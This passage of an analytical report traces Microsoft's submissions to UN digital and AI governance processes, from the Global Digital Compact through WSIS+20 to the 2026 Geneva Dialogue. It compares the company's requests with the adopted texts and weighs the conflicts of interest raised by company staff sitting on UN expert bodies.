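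Many governments instead require companies to keep certain data inside the country. Microsoft argued that this can fragment the internet and make data harder to protect from attack, citing lessons from the war in Ukraine. It also supported strong privacy laws and properly funded regulators. Microsoft has a commercial interest in opposing storage rules, because cloud companies have to build or rent data centres in each country that adopts them, but that doesn't refute its argument. Still, a government may reasonably prefer local storage if it fears that a foreign state could read its files or cut off its access to them. A similar worry probably helped persuade the International Criminal Court to replace its Microsoft software.

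Microsoft asked the UN to treat affordable and meaningful internet access as a fundamental human right. About 2.7 billion people were offline in 2022. The company added that access is little use without affordable devices and digital skills. It backed the UN's target of connecting every household and school by 2030, and repeated its pledge to extend coverage to 250 million people by the end of 2025. A right would go further than a target, because people could hold their government responsible for failing to provide it. Microsoft did not discuss what people could demand under such a right, or who would pay in countries where the government cannot.

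Microsoft also wanted the Compact to recognise the value of multistakeholder approaches, "including in the manner in which the Compact itself is developed". It was asking for companies and civil society to contribute to the drafting, but did not ask for a vote or a veto.

### What Microsoft added for the Pact

Microsoft wrote to the UN again after Guterres appointed his advisory body on AI in October 2023, this time about the Pact for the Future. It repeated its three principles for AI and added "human control", which it explained only as "AI should remain under control." It did not specify whether a person should approve each important decision or only be able to switch the system off. These safeguards have different weaknesses, since an official who approves thousands of decisions a day may stop reading them, and an off switch helps only if somebody notices the problem in time.

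The more ambitious addition was a global framework under which an AI system "certified as safe in one jurisdiction" could also qualify as safe in another. This is a demanding form of regulatory interoperability, which makes it easier for a product that meets one country's rules to be accepted under another's. Four years earlier, Microsoft had thought it might be too soon for any certification scheme.

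A hospital in Kenya might want to buy an AI tool for reading chest X-rays that a German laboratory has already certified. Today the developer may have to prove the tool's safety again. Under a recognition agreement, the two countries' regulators would agree on what "safe" means and which laboratories they trust. The Kenyan regulator would then accept the German certificate, perhaps after a shorter check that the tool works with the hospital's older machines and with local patients.

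Without that last check, Kenya could import a tool that works well only in Germany. Developers might also seek certification in whichever country granted it most easily. Regulators could guard against this by auditing one another's laboratories and suspending recognition when standards fall, but Microsoft described no such safeguards. It was more definite about the technology governments should use. The same submission called the very large cloud services that Microsoft and a few competitors sell "fundamental" to trusted digital public services.

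### The requests and the adopted text

The table compares Microsoft's main requests with the wording that states adopted in the UN General Assembly's *The Pact for the Future* (2024). Microsoft made two of the requests on AI only for the Pact. The table includes them because states dealt with AI mainly in the Compact.

| Microsoft's request | Adopted Compact | Match? |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-based AI rules | A "balanced, inclusive and risk-based approach" | Yes |
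| Outcomes-focused AI rules | No equivalent | No |
| Adaptable rules that follow international standards | An "adaptable" approach, and "interoperable artificial intelligence standards" | Mostly |
| Human control of AI | "Robust human oversight of artificial intelligence systems" | Yes |
| A certificate from one country qualifies in another | "Interoperability and compatibility" of governance approaches, through shared good practice | Partly |
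| Legal frameworks for trusted data flows | Benefits of "secure and trusted cross-border data flows", and consultations on how national rules differ | Partly |
| Connectivity as a human right | A commitment to connect everyone, but no new right | Partly |
| A multistakeholder approach, including in the drafting | A role for companies in digital cooperation; states negotiated the text | Partly |

Microsoft was most successful with its general requests. States were willing to endorse interoperability but not to accept each other's certificates. They agreed to study obstacles to data flows but did not promise to remove them.

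A match between Microsoft's requests and the compact's wording does not show that Microsoft caused the wording. For example, the company had been pressing the UN to use the word "interoperable" since 2023. The zero draft (first full draft) of the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact*, from April 2024, aimed for "equitable international data governance". The revised draft of 26 June 2024 changed this to "equitable and interoperable data governance". The timing would fit successful lobbying by Microsoft, but the zero draft already contained the word in one of its principles, and other groups wanted it too.

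One was the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), an American trade group. In March 2024, CCIA (2024) asked for flexible AI rules aimed at specific harms, strongly supported trusted data flows, and wanted an explicit reference to multistakeholder approaches. These requests are close to Microsoft's, though CCIA put more emphasis on the risk that "overly prescriptive" rules would hold back the technology. At a UN session the next month, CCIA praised the zero draft's language on data flows and interoperability in AI.

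Global Partners Digital, a human rights organisation in London, shared some of these aims for different reasons. Its *Submission to the Global Digital Compact (GDC) zero draft* (2024) also called for multistakeholder governance and more compatible approaches to AI, but with the UN's human rights office helping to bring them about. The organisation also wanted the Compact to list uses of AI that states should give up because nobody can operate them in line with human rights law, such as social scoring and systems that infer people's emotions, but states did not adopt the list.

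Microsoft succeeded mostly on points that a trade association and a human rights group had also raised. States softened or left out its more distinctive requests, which were for outcomes-focused rules, recognition of foreign certificates and a human right to connectivity. This pattern gives little reason to credit Microsoft in particular, though the company may have helped keep popular ideas in the draft.

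### The dispute over corporate influence

On the eve of the summit, Sharrock wrote in *Microsoft at the 79th session of United Nations General Assembly* that the company was "the only private sector participant" to have given its views at every opportunity open to stakeholders. The United Nations' *Global Digital Compact Section* lists six stakeholder sessions between February and August 2024, as well as a call for written comments and the sessions of 2023. Microsoft does not appear to have published its comments on the 2024 drafts, so outsiders cannot easily confirm Sharrock's statement and cannot see which words the company tried to change at the drafting stage, when lobbying usually becomes most specific.

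This kind of attendance takes staff and money. A small software firm in Nairobi or a volunteer group in Lima formally had the same right to speak, but few such organizations can follow a negotiation for eighteen months. Large companies may also receive invitations that others don't. At the summit, Microsoft executive Juan Lavista Ferres spoke in a session that the presidents of Estonia and the Maldives chaired, according to Digital Watch's *(Interactive Dialogue 3) Summit of the Future*.

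Some civil society groups had objected to this kind of access before the Compact. In 2021, the Just Net Coalition and more than 170 other organisations opposed a new high-level multistakeholder body planned in Guterres's Roadmap, because they expected the largest technology companies to dominate it. They argued that the UN should work out how to regulate these companies, and that a body with the companies as partners would not do so. Global Partners Digital supported multistakeholder governance but regretted that the zero draft did not address "power concentration and market dominance". It warned that dominant firms can leave people with fewer ways to find information and express themselves.

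Participation also had defenders outside industry. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital rights group, argued in its *UN Digital Compact Comments* (2024) that global standards would suffer if the process did not include all stakeholders. Companies also build and pay for many of the networks the Compact is meant to extend, and they can tell diplomats when a proposed rule will not work. If the UN excluded them, they would still lobby national ministries, where the public would see even less of what they asked for.

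The critics gained ground on the issue that worried Global Partners Digital most directly. In the adopted Compact, states agreed that fair inclusion in the digital economy requires them to tackle concentrations of technological capacity and market power. If large companies had controlled the process, it would hardly have produced that sentence. But the sentence sets no measures or deadlines, so critics can still argue that companies influenced what states left vague. The best remedy seems to be for the UN to publish every comment on every draft with the sender's name, so that people can compare the requests with the final text.

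### The 2025 review

The UN published Microsoft's proposed edits, paragraph by paragraph, for WSIS+20, the UN's review of its information society goals. The General Assembly adopted the review's outcome by consensus on 17 December 2025, according to *WSIS+20 Review*, a page from ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency.

Microsoft wanted the text to be more positive about AI. Early in the review, the company disputed a statement that the world had a deficit of AI governance, pointing to recent UN resolutions and to work by the G7, the OECD and others. The next draft listed concerns about AI's effects on jobs, the environment, human rights and the reliability of information. Microsoft asked negotiators to add that AI could also advance human rights.

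The AI section of the UN General Assembly's *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* (2025) does not include the deficit, that list of concerns or Microsoft's addition. It mainly covers training, computing power and open AI models for developing countries, and it notes the approach to AI that states had agreed in the Compact, including a scientific panel and a global dialogue. Elsewhere in the document, states recognised that emerging technologies carry risks, "some of which are not yet fully known", and that people must oversee these technologies.

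Microsoft had less success with passages that might lead to regulation. It feared that the sentence on market power, which had returned in the review, could invite "excessive regulation, protectionist measures, or structural interventions", the last of which could include breaking up companies. States kept the sentence almost word for word. They also kept a request that companies share data for official statistics, which Microsoft had wanted them to clarify, and a call for international standards on the design and repair of digital products, which Microsoft thought might create new obligations.

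Microsoft's requests on energy use had more mixed results. The zero draft had called for global reporting standards on the environmental impact of digital technology, and Microsoft wanted an assessment of the costs and aims of any new reporting rules. The next draft omitted the call. Microsoft then asked states to "note the concerns" about the energy demand of data centres and AI, rather than say that they were concerned themselves. The states declined and added water consumption to their stated concerns.

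Microsoft sometimes asked for stronger commitments. It twice proposed that national policies should support "digital rights" as well as innovation, and states left the phrase out both times. But it preferred softer language on companies' own duties. The draft called on the private sector to "ensure" that respect for human rights is part of how it designs and uses technology. Microsoft suggested that companies "incorporate" such respect, but states kept "ensure".

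The review also addressed Microsoft's 2019 complaint that unstable voluntary donations were holding back the IGF. States made the forum a permanent part of the UN, as many governments and civil society groups had also wanted, and asked Guterres to propose a sustainable way to fund it.

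## Microsoft and the UN's advisory body on AI

Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, was a member of the High-level Advisory Body on AI, which Secretary-General António Guterres formed in October 2023 to recommend how countries should govern AI together. In May 2024, while the body was still working, she and Brad Smith presented Microsoft's own proposals in a book, *Global Governance* (2024). The body and Microsoft agreed that governments need a shared scientific account of AI's risks. The body wanted a larger role for the UN, while Microsoft proposed stricter duties for companies that build or host the most capable AI.

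### Members in a personal capacity

The Advisory Body could analyse and recommend, but it could not make rules. In *High-Level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence*, the UN planned for up to 32 experts from governments, companies and civil society, and asked outsiders to support their work. Guterres appointed 39 experts, who served in a personal capacity, so Crampton did not formally represent Microsoft.

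Several other members came from technology companies. James Manyika of Google co-chaired the Advisory Body with Carme Artigas, then Spain's state secretary for digitalisation and AI. Mira Murati was OpenAI's chief technology officer when Guterres appointed her, Hiroaki Kitano held the same job at Sony, and Nazneen Rajani worked at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for download.

Microsoft also put its corporate views to the UN by sending written comments on the Pact and the Compact and by discussing its book. Smith and Crampton (2024) wrote in *Global governance*, a blog post about the book, that the company had hosted or joined more than a dozen such conversations by September.

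### Why Microsoft started from functions

In 2023, people who wanted international rules for AI often proposed copying an existing institution. That October, Microsoft invited experts on several such institutions to a day-long workshop at its campus in Redmond, near Seattle. Their case studies fill much of the book. Microsoft wrote the opening chapter, which contains its proposals, and Julia Morse, a political scientist, wrote a chapter on how international organisations work.

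Microsoft took its main model for enforcement from civil aviation. Governments agree on safety standards through the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), with a lot of help from industry experts. ICAO audits countries but cannot punish them, so enforcement comes from the United States and the European Union, which may restrict flights from countries with poor ratings. Microsoft likewise wanted countries to write AI safety standards together and enforce them at home.

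Microsoft looked to climate science for a way to settle disputed facts. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) recruits volunteer scientists to review research and write reports that reflect a consensus. Microsoft thought this worked best when the UN's climate negotiators supplied the questions. It suggested that AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, could supply questions to AI researchers in the same way. Morse warns that governments can put off action by saying they are waiting for the experts to agree.

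Nuclear energy was the strictest example. States declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks the declarations with inspections, cameras and samples. In return, they get help with civilian nuclear power. The agency can report a violator to the UN Security Council but cannot make the Council act. It reported North Korea in 1993, but the Council imposed no sanctions for years. Microsoft admired the technical help and the layers of checking but did not propose international inspectors for AI. It expected many governments to fear that inspections would leak sensitive information.

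None of these institutions does everything that AI seems to need. Microsoft therefore decided to ask which jobs need doing, and to leave open whether one organisation or several should do them. Morse's history supports this approach. Governments founded many treaty organisations after the Second World War, but since the Cold War they have preferred informal groups, which can be just as effective. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering, is not based on a treaty. It publishes lists of countries that fall short. Banks then charge clients from those countries more, and the countries usually improve.

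Starting from functions avoids an argument about whether AI resembles uranium or aeroplanes, but it also makes it easy to postpone the hardest problem, which is who can make a powerful country or company comply. The Advisory Body had taken a similar approach in its interim report of December 2023, which listed the functions that international AI governance should perform before proposing any institutions. The resemblance is poor evidence that Microsoft influenced the Advisory Body, because Microsoft cited the interim report in its book and could as easily have taken the idea from there.

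### Layers, outcomes and functions

Microsoft described AI governance as three layers. Companies and technical experts write standards for safety and security, national governments pass laws that build on those standards, and international agreements deal with problems that cross borders. At the international level, Microsoft wanted to control the most serious risks, make regulations interoperable, and achieve "inclusive progress", meaning that people everywhere can use AI and help to develop it.

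Four functions would help to produce these outcomes:

- monitoring and managing global risks, as the Financial Stability Board does for banking crises
- setting common standards and helping countries to apply them consistently, as ICAO does
- building scientific agreement on risks and on which safety practices work, as the IPCC does
- widening access to computing, models and skills, as the physics laboratory CERN does when its member states share equipment

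For interoperability, Microsoft wanted to build on a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI that the G7, a group of large rich democracies, had agreed on in October 2023. The OECD would design a common way for companies to report how they follow the code, and national regulators could reuse it. Microsoft wanted this done quickly, before the EU and others had settled the details of their own rules, because changing national laws later is harder.

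It called for more investment in internet connections, computing, training and projects with a social purpose to make progress inclusive. It mostly listed what governments and companies, including Microsoft, were already spending. It also accepted that developers may need to restrict access to the most capable models until they have dealt with the risks.

The proposals on risk were the most detailed and would have required the most from companies. Safety institutes would develop common standards and tests. Developers would notify their home government before training a highly capable model, and governments would share this information with one another. Later, governments would license the companies that supply the computing power.

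### How the scheme would handle a biological weapon

Microsoft cites the use of AI to help with chemical or biological weapons as an example of a global risk, and Morse suggests starting with this risk because governments broadly agree about it. Suppose a Canadian company wants to train a very capable model in a Japanese data centre. Experts from the safety institutes would already have agreed on how to test whether a model gives an attacker serious help with making a pathogen, and on how much help is too much.

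Before training, the company would notify the Canadian government and explain how it plans to assess and reduce the risks. The data centre's operator would ask for proof of that notice and tell the Japanese government that a customer was using an unusually large amount of computing power. The two governments would then compare their records to find any undeclared training runs.

Canadian officials, or an outside assessor accredited by the safety institutes, would test the finished model with its safeguards in place. If it still gave dangerous help, the company would have to fix it before release. If the model passed, Japan could accept the result without repeating every test. The operator would need a Japanese licence, which would require it to check its customers' approvals and protect its machines from thieves.

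The scheme has a gap when a developer works in a country that has not joined. Under Microsoft's proposal, the developer could notify a participating government but could not be required to. If the developer then published the model for anyone to download, an attacker could run it on private machines, with no licensed operator to ask questions. The scheme would therefore work better against careless companies in participating countries than against determined ones elsewhere.

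Computing power is also a rough guide to how dangerous a model is. In 2024 the United States required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, while the EU set its threshold for extra scrutiny ten times lower, at 10^25. A smaller model trained on biological data could fall below both thresholds and still be dangerous. Microsoft acknowledged that these thresholds do not measure dangerous abilities directly and expected better tests to supplement or replace them.

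Microsoft is a cloud company, so it would itself need the licence it was proposing. That counts in its favour, though a large company can afford the security and legal staff more easily than a small competitor. Governments could reduce this advantage by requiring licences only from operators that train or host the most capable models, which is roughly what Microsoft suggested.

### What the Advisory Body recommended

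The Advisory Body published its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, in September 2024, with seven recommendations. The table lists them alongside the closest proposals in the May edition of Microsoft's book.

| Advisory Body | Microsoft's book |
|---|---|
| An international scientific panel | Scientific consensus on the IPCC's model |
| A regular policy dialogue at the UN | Regular meetings of safety institutes, linked to the AI summits that Britain began in 2023 |
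| An exchange for AI standards | Common standards through safety institutes, the OECD and technical bodies |
| A network to build countries' AI skills and institutions | Training and technical help |
| A global fund for AI | More investment, but no global fund |
| A global framework for AI data | No equivalent |
| An AI office in the UN Secretariat | No equivalent |

Microsoft and the Advisory Body agreed most closely on science, standards and training. The Advisory Body went further on money and permanent institutions, proposing a fund for countries that cannot afford computing power and a UN office with staff to coordinate its other recommendations. Microsoft wanted more duties for companies, since none of the Advisory Body's seven recommendations would require developers to notify anyone or data centres to obtain licences. The Advisory Body considered an international agency with powers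 to monitor and enforce, but did not recommend one at that stage. It said that states might need one if the risks became more serious.

They also differed on which countries should take part. The Advisory Body looked at seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN and found that 118 countries belonged to none of them. Microsoft relied heavily on such groups, especially the G7, the OECD and the safety institutes. Small groups can move faster, and Morse finds that informal standards often work best among like-minded states. But Microsoft's scheme needs as many governments as possible to enforce its rules, and a government has little reason to enforce rules it had no part in writing.

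Microsoft moved closer to the Advisory Body's position in September 2024, when it issued an updated edition. Smith and Crampton wrote that people had urged them to say more about the need for strong science, and that the UN was well placed to build consensus. They still wanted a mix of old and new institutions and did not propose a UN office or fund.

### The Scientific Panel and American opposition

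In August 2025, the General Assembly created two of the recommended institutions: the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Minkara, writing for the UN's information centre in Washington, calls the panel a direct product of the Advisory Body's recommendation. The panel reviews existing research and publishes a report each year, but does not make rules.

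The panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The UN chose them from more than 2,600 candidates, according to its *Newly Appointed Panel on Artificial Intelligence Will Provide Rigorous, Independent, Scientific Insight*. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa are co-chairs. One member, Girmaw Abebe Tadesse, leads Microsoft's AI for Good Lab in Kenya, according to the UN's *Panel Members*. Another, Joelle Barral, is a research director at Google DeepMind, as CTV News reported.

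The United States opposed the panel and asked for a recorded vote when the General Assembly appointed its members on 12 February 2026. UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* notes an objection that the panel exceeded the UN's mandate. The Assembly approved the list 117 to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States, according to Particle.news' *UN General Assembly Approves 40-Member AI Panel Over U.S. Objection*. In September 2025, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios had told the Security Council that his government rejected any attempt by international bodies to take central control of AI.

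American opposition does more damage to Microsoft's 2024 scheme than to the panel. Scientists can review evidence without Washington's approval, but a system of notices and licences would miss many of the leading developers and cloud companies if it left out the United States. Morse had observed that strong international institutions usually had American support. In January 2025, Donald Trump also revoked the executive order that set the American reporting threshold, so part of what Microsoft had hoped to build on was already gone.

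### Microsoft at the Geneva Dialogue

The Global Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. It drew more than 3,000 participants and delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. Unlike the expert bodies, it did not admit people attending solely in a personal capacity, as eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) explains. Companies could take part as companies, and Smith gave a keynote for Microsoft on the second day.

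Smith began with the gap in AI use between rich and poor countries. By Microsoft's measure, 27% of working-age people in the Global North used AI, compared with 15% in the Global South. He expected the northern rate to be more than double the southern one within a year. To close the gap, he said, countries would need electricity, internet connections, digital skills, and models that work equally well in many languages. He then discussed people's worries about jobs, and after that governance, which he said had fallen behind the technology. He mentioned cybersecurity as a growing risk that year and biology as a risk for future years.

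He asked governments to include everyone and make their rules interoperable, and said the UN and its agencies had "an indispensable role to play". He did not repeat Microsoft's proposals for notifying governments or licensing data centres.

The American representative, Katie Strickland, told the same meeting that voluntary cooperation between government and industry was the only approach to AI security that could adapt quickly enough, according to the transcript in the UN's *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*. She hoped that sharing American AI with partner countries would lead to bilateral diplomacy. Smith was much warmer about the UN than his own government, but he did not ask the UN to take on any power that Washington had opposed.

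Guterres asked for more in the UN's *Setting the Scene*, calling for common minimum standards for the most advanced systems and saying he would soon send the Assembly proposals for a Global Fund for AI. Pakistan and Zimbabwe supported the idea of a fund in their speeches, but Smith did not mention it.

### From risk to access

Microsoft's emphasis has changed since 2024, at least in what it tells the UN and developing countries. The book put risk first and gave it the most detailed proposals. At an AI summit in India in February 2026, the company put access first. Smith and Crampton said in *We need to act with urgency to address the growing AI divide* that Microsoft was on pace to invest $50 billion by the end of the decade to help bring AI to the Global South. The programme covers infrastructure, skills, AI in more languages, local innovation and the tracking of progress, according to New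 Kerala's *Microsoft's $50B AI Push for Global South* (2026).

In his speech there, Smith compared AI to electricity, which 700 million people still lack, as Digital Watch's *Keynote-Brad Smith* (2026) reports. Crampton, who works on responsible AI, spoke on a panel about widening access to trustworthy systems.

The change is in emphasis, because inclusive progress was already one of the three outcomes in 2024 and Smith still spoke of risk in Geneva. He said more about danger than the *Joint Business Statement at UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), which the International Chamber of Commerce coordinated. The statement lists seven priorities for governments, mostly about infrastructure, data, skills and flexible rules, and does not mention weapons or loss of control over AI.

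Microsoft was partly responding to its audience. Many developing countries came to Geneva to ask for computing power, money and training, and Indonesia's minister described her position as "capacity before compliance". American politics had also made a request for licensing much less likely to succeed. Access also suits Microsoft commercially, because new users and data centres bring it business, while licensing would add to its costs.

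The $50 billion is an investment, so Microsoft presumably expects a return on much of it. KQ2, an American broadcaster, compared it with the roughly $80 billion that the company had put into data centres in a single year, more than half of it in the United States. The $50 billion could still do a great deal of good, but Microsoft chooses where to spend it, while a UN fund might let governments choose their own priorities and suppliers.

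Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute who had served on the Advisory Body, argued in Geneva that access and safety are one agenda, because countries without AI expertise face the same dangers as everyone else but have no say in managing them. To gain that expertise, a government needs people who can test advanced models, as well as training in how to use a chatbot. Microsoft suggested this kind of technical help in 2024, but Smith left it out in Geneva.

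### Should company staff sit on expert bodies?

The usual objection to members like Crampton is that they help design the rules for their own industry. Crampton served in a personal capacity, which only partly answers the objection. Microsoft did not own the seat, but she kept her job, her salary and her knowledge of what would hurt the company. She also signed the foreword to Microsoft's book on AI governance while advising the UN on the same subject. The book mentions her membership, so she did not hide the overlap, but few people could keep two such roles entirely separate.

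Defenders can reply, as with Microsoft's written submissions, that companies know their own systems best. Tallinn, who wants much stronger international control of AI, said in Geneva that governments know far less. An advisory body without company experts might recommend tests that nobody can run. But that imbalance also makes it harder for the other members to notice when a company's expert leaves something out.

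The Advisory Body's recommendations give little support to the idea that Microsoft captured it. The body recommended a fund and a UN office that Microsoft's book had not proposed. It left out duties for developers and data centres, but Microsoft had publicly suggested those duties, so the omission is hard to blame on Crampton. Reluctant governments seem a likelier reason. However, the final report was a collective text, so outsiders cannot tell from it who argued for what.

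Ties other than employment also matter. Another member, Ian Bremmer, founded the firm that owns GZERO Media, Microsoft's partner on a video series. Nothing suggests that this tie affected his advice, but a rule that covered only members' employers would not apply to it.

Industry's role varies considerably among the institutions in Microsoft's book. ICAO consults companies heavily, and governments then approve the standards. The IAEA built its inspection system even though the nuclear industry, according to IAEA expert Trevor Findlay, had little involvement in the agency until recently. Company experts are therefore useful but not needed at every stage, and they do the least harm when others make the decisions.

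Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, wanted the Dialogue to hear from more than a few companies and investors. She argued in Geneva that workers and other people affected by AI have evidence of their own, and that the UN should give them a defined way to contribute to its decisions. This would balance the companies' expertise without losing it.

The conflict of interest is narrower on the Scientific Panel, because its members judge evidence and do not propose institutions. It becomes serious when the evidence concerns a member's own employer. A Microsoft scientist can help assess research on AI in African hospitals, but should leave any finding about the safety of Microsoft's models to other panel members.
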